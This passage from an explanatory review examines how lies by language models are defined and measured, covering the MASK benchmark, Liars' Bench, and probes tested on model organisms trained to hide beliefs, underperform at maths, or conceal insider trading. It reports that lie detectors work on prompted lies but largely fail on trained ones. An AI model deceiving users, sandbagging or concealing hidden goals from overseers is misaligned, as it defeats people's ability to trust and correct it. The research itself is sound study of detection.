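These definitions disagree about a model told to be "a staunch conspiracy theorist". Asked about the 1969 Moon landing, it answered that the government obviously faked it and filmed it on a Hollywood set. This is a lie by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, because the default assistant says the landing was real. It is also a lie if contradicting a belief held in any context is enough, assuming that the default assistant's answer expresses a belief. For Cooney and colleagues, it is a lie only if the model still believes the landing was real while playing the part, and they warn that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. Whether it is a lie by the traditional definition also depends on the audience. A user who wrote the instruction knows the answer is a performance, while one who doesn't know about the instruction may be deceived, though it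 would still be unclear whether the model intended that.

The default belief causes the opposite problem when a model lies all the time. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to hide this belief. When the model translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of "pleased" and cited the user's sex as the reason in its written reasoning. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information. This is as clear a lie as a language model could be expected to tell. But the model normally gives this denial, so the denial would count as its default belief unless we treat the training as an incentive to lie.

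If a statement counts as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model believes in any context, confusion can be misclassified as lying. Suppose a model repeats the Great Wall myth in one conversation but rejects it after a calculation in another. If the second answer counts as a belief, the first counts as a lie, even if the model never connected the two.

### How MASK tests for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates lying from being wrong. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a factual question with a known answer. One example, from Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the test, is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.

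1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement or a grant proposal that a false claim would improve.
2. Separately, and without the pressure, the testers ask the model a neutral question about the same claim three times.
3. If the three answers agree and the claim is a yes-or-no one, the testers ask two related questions, whose answers should fit the first if the model really holds the belief.
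4. If any of these answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the claim.
5. Another language model, the judge, works out what each reply commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" is a commitment, and "some people say" is not.
6. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A match is honest and a mismatch is a lie. If the model avoided committing itself under pressure, the program records an evasion.

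When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic judge's 86.4% of the time. The test has no belief check when the prompt supplies the fact. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* counts 274 such examples among the 1,000 public ones, and scoring them requires assuming that the model believes the fact in the prompt.

Ren and colleagues include the intention to deceive in their definition of lying, but they build that intention into the scenarios instead of checking whether the model has it. This matters when a user asks for disinformation to send to other people, because the user isn't deceived and the model is closer to writing on the user's behalf than to making a claim of its own. About half of the disinformation prompts ask outright for a position that contradicts the model's beliefs, compared with 15 to 25% in most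 categories of the test.

The researchers also checked whether a model would admit to lying. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, they asked it about its answers in a way meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its persona. Among the answers that the test had classed as honest or as lies, GPT-4o's replies agreed with the classification 83.6% of the time. So GPT-4o could usually identify afterwards when it had contradicted its ordinary answer. This is weaker evidence for what Cooney and colleagues require, that the ordinary answer was active when the model made the false statement.

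### What the scores mean

The main score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie:

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

If a model's honesty score is the share of examples in which it doesn't lie, evasions and cases of no belief both raise the score, so a model can look honest because it knows very little. In Ren and colleagues' results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and was explicitly honest in 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was honest in 47.6%. Llama therefore scores 86.9% and Claude 73.4%. If we count only the examples classed as honest or as lies, Claude scores higher, with 64% honest to Llama's 51%.

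In early 2025, ten leading models lied in between 27% and 63% of the examples. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. Some newer models do much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model, a score it describes as comparable to those of the other models it tested. Its score is the proportion of honest responses, so it may not be comparable with scores that also give credit for evasion.

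The replication project tested seven newer models. Most were about as honest as the old trend predicted, or less so, but two were clearly more honest. Honesty also hasn't risen steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. A low honesty score may therefore partly reflect a model's willingness to state falsehoods it considers harmless, and be weaker evidence of whether it would lie when the stakes are high.

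MASK is more useful for comparing models than for identifying individual lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* found that MASK's verdicts often disagreed with those of a judge that read the whole conversation. Each example tests a single claim, and models often lied about something else or deceived in another way.

### Disputed and fictional claims

Ren and colleagues left opinions, widely debated questions, obvious role-play and fictional settings out of their test. They also avoided prompts that offer new evidence, since those could change what the model believes. These choices make the verdicts easier to trust, but they exclude most of the cases where contradictory training text makes a model's belief hard to identify. The Great Wall myth could qualify if the prompt gave the model a realistic reason to repeat it. Holmes's address couldn't, because it is fictional,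 and a question about the number of planets would need careful wording to avoid the dispute over Pluto.

Researchers can compare a model's statements with its beliefs without knowing the right answer. If a model consistently denied free will when asked several neutral questions but affirmed it under pressure to please a religious user, that would be evidence of a lie, whether or not free will exists. In practice, many models would answer that philosophers disagree, and the judge would find no position to compare.

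The table shows what evidence would help to classify each of three statements made by an assistant.

| Statement | Lie | Error | Performance | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | It tells neutral users that the wall isn't visible, but tells a fan of the myth that it is, while its reasoning notes that this is false. | It says so in every setting and recommends an ordinary camera for photographing the wall from the Moon. | A user asked it to write lines for a boastful tour guide. | It affirms the myth when asked directly and denies it after a calculation, with no reason to mislead anyone. |
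| The Solar System has nine planets. | It knows that the user wants the current official count and that this is eight, but says nine to please someone who misses Pluto. | It never learned of the 2006 vote and also says that astronomers counted nine in 2010. | It is playing a teacher in a scene set in 1998. | It alternates between eight and nine, and its answers about the outermost planet vary too. |
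| Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street. | It knows that Holmes is fictional but presents him as a real resident to someone writing a history of London. | It expects to find Holmes in the 1891 census. | It is writing a new story with Watson as the narrator. | Whether it says that Holmes existed depends on small changes in wording. |

Some uses of these sentences fit none of the columns. In a quiz about Conan Doyle's stories, the sentence about Holmes is true. If an assistant knows about the 2006 vote but thinks the astronomers chose a bad definition, it is expressing an opinion when it says there are nine planets. It would be lying only if it claimed that astronomers agreed with it.

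Evidence that a model lied is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. A model that changes its answer for a fan of the myth may have taken the fan's confidence as evidence and changed its mind, which would make its answer an error. Written reasoning that calls the claim false is good evidence against this, but many models answer without any. In those cases, researchers could check whether the model still relies on the facts elsewhere in the same conversation. If it tells the fan that the wall is visible but chooses a lens strong enough for the real distance, it probably hasn't changed its mind.

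### Judging truth instead of honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes a way around these difficulties. It distinguishes an honest system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids saying what is false. Truthfulness can be judged without settling what a system believes or intends, and users need protection from false statements whatever the cause. The paper suggests holding AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. An assistant that repeats the Great Wall myth would fail this standard whether it was lying, mistaken or guessing, because the correct answer is easy to find.

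A dishonest model can meet a standard of truthfulness. A model that believes there are nine planets but says "eight" for a reward would pass. It may be just as willing to say what it disbelieves when the rewarded answer is false, and a test of its true statements would not reveal this.

Applying the standard also requires someone to decide what is false. For the Great Wall, the evidence is good enough that almost any competent judge would do. For the French duchy to which Wikipedia gives two dates, a historian would have to examine the records. Astronomers have no special authority over how everyone else uses the word "planet", and no one can judge claims about free will, just as no one could settle bets on them. Evans and colleagues propose institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release, but warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship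 and propaganda.

A judge could avoid taking sides by requiring models to report disagreements and attribute each claim to those who make it. This would often work well, but someone would still have to decide which questions are open. An assistant that presented the Great Wall myth as one side of a debate would mislead people even if it attributed every claim correctly.

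## Checking whether a lie detector works

Testing a lie detector requires a set of statements that contradict what the model believed when it made them. Such a set is harder to obtain than a set of false statements, because someone has to determine what the model believed rather than what is true.

### The circle

A lie detector classifies a model's statement as a lie or not, based on the text, the activations or the answers to further questions. To measure its accuracy, researchers need some statements they already know to be lies, so they have to establish what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method has already identified, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

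Hospitals check a quick test by comparing its results with those of a slower, better one. Researchers can't check a lie detector for language models this way, because nobody has a better test for what a model believes.

Wrong labels also distort a detector's score. Suppose that half the statements in a test carry the label "lie", that a proportion *a* of the labels in each half are right, and that the detector's verdicts are right in a proportion *d* of cases. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, verdict and label agree in a proportion

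a × d + (1 − a) × (1 − d)

of cases. With perfect labels, a perfect detector scores 1 and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the two score 0.75 and 0.70. A flawed detector can even beat a perfect one if it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. For example, if the labeller counts everything a model says in character as a lie, a detector of role-play will look excellent.

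### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for trustworthy labels in existing tests and found few, as they report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways an apparent example of this can be something else.

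A model's false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting by reflex, like the stick insect. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

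A statement that MASK labels a lie may be role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, then had him assure the President that all was well. MASK labels this a lie, but Gemini seems to have been writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, the larger, newer ones mostly said no. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompt. But the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't show what a model assumes while it is playing the part.

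A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. Gemini almost always returned to its real identity after a MASK prompt, but rarely did after the Qwen prompt. Telling Gemini to "pretend you are Qwen" or giving it an obviously fictional character to play didn't have this lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt can change Gemini's belief about which model it is, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest error rather than a lie.

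They reject the explanation that Gemini was just following its instructions, because when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it dropped the pretence on request. This is good evidence but not decisive. An obedient model told that it *is* Qwen might treat a request to stop pretending as irrelevant, because it was never told to pretend.

### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, one of which is to look for any statement that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction should count.

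Researchers could instead take labels from the model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it is going to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it intends to. But every lie the model doesn't write about would be labelled "honest". A detector could then score well by recognising talk of deception, and nobody would know whether it worked on lies the model hadn't written about.

After finetuning a specific belief into a model, researchers still have to check that the model holds it, which is harder if the model has also learned to deny it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect the model's other behavior as well as what it says about them.

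Deception by AI agents in ordinary use would make more convincing test cases, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But there are more possible innocent explanations in real situations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically outside constructed tests. There may be more cases now, since *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which autonomous agents tried to mislead people.

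The last workaround is to develop a detector on simple lies and hope it also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can check this without examples of strategic lies.

Another of their proposals avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally good players play a game in which lying helps, so each should win half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is probably useful. The detector would have to work in several different games, though, because in Werewolf it could succeed just by recognising who is a werewolf.

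### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues took the approach of looking for any statement a model believes to be false. Their Liars' Bench (2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In general, a reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief. The table draws on the descriptions by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

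| Set of examples | How the model lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Told to deceive, it misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly |
| Convincing game | It claims the opposite of its established description of itself |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know |
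| Insider trading | As a trading agent, it hides its use of inside information |
| Gender-Secret | After finetuning, it denies knowing whether the user is a man or a woman |
| Soft-Trigger | After finetuning, it answers falsely when a trigger appears |

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than guessing on most of these sets when their threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On the knowledge reports, one probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't identify the lies in the knowledge reports either, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

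A lie detector can also score well on this set by detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that checking only for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. For this comparison, they built a probe from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial.

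The probe scored 0.793. To check how much of that could be luck, a thousand random directions in the activations were also tested, and 97.5% of them scored below 0.733. The probe also beat chance clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. So some models do seem to carry a sign of knowing the answer while they deny it. However, the lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the probe may have detected something about the questions instead.

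Detectors also transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on the instructed lies and tested them on up to three other sets. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on the other kinds. Training on more instructed lies often lowered the AUROC on the other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which the other sets may not contain.

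Cooney and colleagues checked the question bank behind the harm-pressure sets and estimate that roughly a third of it may be mislabelled. In Llama's harm-pressure choices, their checking model disputed the official answer in 34% of the examples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. A disputed example can still be a lie. If a model always gives the same wrong answer under neutral conditions, it may believe that answer, and contradicting it would then be a lie. But if a question has two defensible answers, a model that switches between them may be undecided rather than lying.

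### Two hopes for detectors

How good a detector has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope for detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many for auditing a model. A detector could do this even if it responded to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically, because investigators would combine it with other evidence. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", even if the model is trying to conceal the goal.

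The difference matters for a 2025 result from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies in role-play scenarios while flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code didn't match the described method. The probe judges an answer by its average score over all tokens, but the code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

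Suppose that, before any test, there is an even chance that a model knows it has a hidden goal. It denies having one, and the detector raises no alarm. The remaining chance that the model is lying is

miss rate / (miss rate + 0.99)

where 0.99 is the proportion of honest answers that pass. If the detector catches 96% of lies, this comes to about 4%, which would satisfy the strong hope. If it catches 73.2%, it comes to 21%. Both figures assume that the probe works as well on a hidden goal as it does on role-play.

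### Lies by instruction and lies by training

Cooney and colleagues tested that assumption. They collected trivia questions that models answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then instructed the models to be honest or to lie, for various reasons. They used the resulting test set of about 5,000 examples on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters.

They also wanted model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. They reviewed seven existing families of organisms with public weights, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of these organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. When asked about hidden habits it had never been trained to have, Llama said it had them in 17.5 to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen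 models.

So they trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations on AI safety, promoting itself, doing badly at mathematics in English, or assuming the user's gender. Like the organism that hid its belief that its user was a woman, each one reasons openly about its behaviour but denies it in its answer. The researchers kept only examples where the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

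Because the organisms had also learned to write this reasoning, the researchers tested for the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. Organisms with a belief about the user's sex acted on it in 60% of new cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. A comparable organism from Liars' Bench did so in 49%.

The researchers compared four detectors:

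- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and answer;
- the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows median scores for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

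| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. On trained lies, the three in the table lost most of their usefulness. Their AUROCs fell less than their balanced accuracies, so part of the problem is the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers. A detector can rank many lies above honest answers and still flag very few of them if its threshold is too high. One that caught 5% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

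The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's sex in a prompt, without finetuning, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, while the other two in the table stayed close to 0.5. Finetuning therefore seems to have weakened the "did you lie?" probe, whereas the other two don't work on this kind of secret even without finetuning.

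The judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected these lies because the reasoning revealed them, which favours any detector that reads reasoning. The score is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect a model that lies without writing about it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are well short of achieving the strong hope and that the weak one remains plausible. Even this conclusion may not apply to lies that arise in other ways, since all 13 organisms come from two closely related models and one training method.

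### Larger probes and the same circle

Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported much better results. They trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half honest and half containing a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so they can be identified from the text alone. They then tested the probes on eight organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denied both goals it had and goals it didn't have. The AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's sex, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

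This is progress, but the labels again depended on written reasoning, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the reasoning had flagged. A much simpler method also did as well as their main probe. They asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of one track of a recent lie-detection competition also relied on the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. Many of the lies in current tests may therefore be ones that can be at least partly detected by asking the model about them.

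Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not believe, in that context, that it has the hidden goal. When they put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This is compatible with the reasoning that Cooney and colleagues observed, since a model might be aware of a habit while doing mathematics but not while answering questions about itself. This way of arguing is risky because if a low score always counts against the label instead of the detector, no result could show that the detector has failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues did look for independent evidence, including a check with activation oracles.

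### When the belief is in doubt

Most of these tests use claims where the model's belief should be easy to establish. Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the model got right, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded those that the default assistant got wrong. A detector that passes such tests could still fail on claims where the training text disagrees, and the labels for those claims are much less certain.

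Suppose a model says that there are eight planets when asked neutrally, but nine in a conversation set in 2005. A labeller who compares the two answers will record a lie. But the date may have changed what year the model thinks it is, just as the prompt about Qwen seems to have changed what Gemini took itself to be. If so, "nine" is sincere, and a detector that doesn't flag it is right, although the test will count it as a miss. Asking the model what year it is would help, but a model playing a role might also answer "2005".

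Fiction causes the opposite error. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The probe also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a spokesperson for Boeing, possibly because a lie would have suited the role better. Such a probe might well flag a new story about Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A test containing only lies and plain factual answers would not reveal this fault, so a test should also include stories that are clearly not deceptive.

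On disputed claims, labels meant to show whether a model is lying can reflect the labeller's opinion instead of the model's belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had a Claude model judge whether each answer was false. On all but the smallest model, their probes separated the answers judged deceptive from those judged truthful with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The models sometimes gave the truthful answers themselves, which is some evidence that they knew them. But the judge compared the answers with what it took to be the facts, not with what each model consistently said under neutral conditions. The probes may therefore have detected that the models disbelieved the official position, or only some other difference between the two kinds of answer. On a question like free will, labels made this way would record only whether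 the model agreed with the judge.

Researchers can still measure a lie detector's false alarms on questions where the model has no determinate belief. If the model has no settled view on whether people have free will, then by the traditional definition it isn't lying when it says that they do or that they don't, so any alarm is false. The rate of these alarms would show how often the detector flags indecision as dishonesty, but not how many lies it misses.
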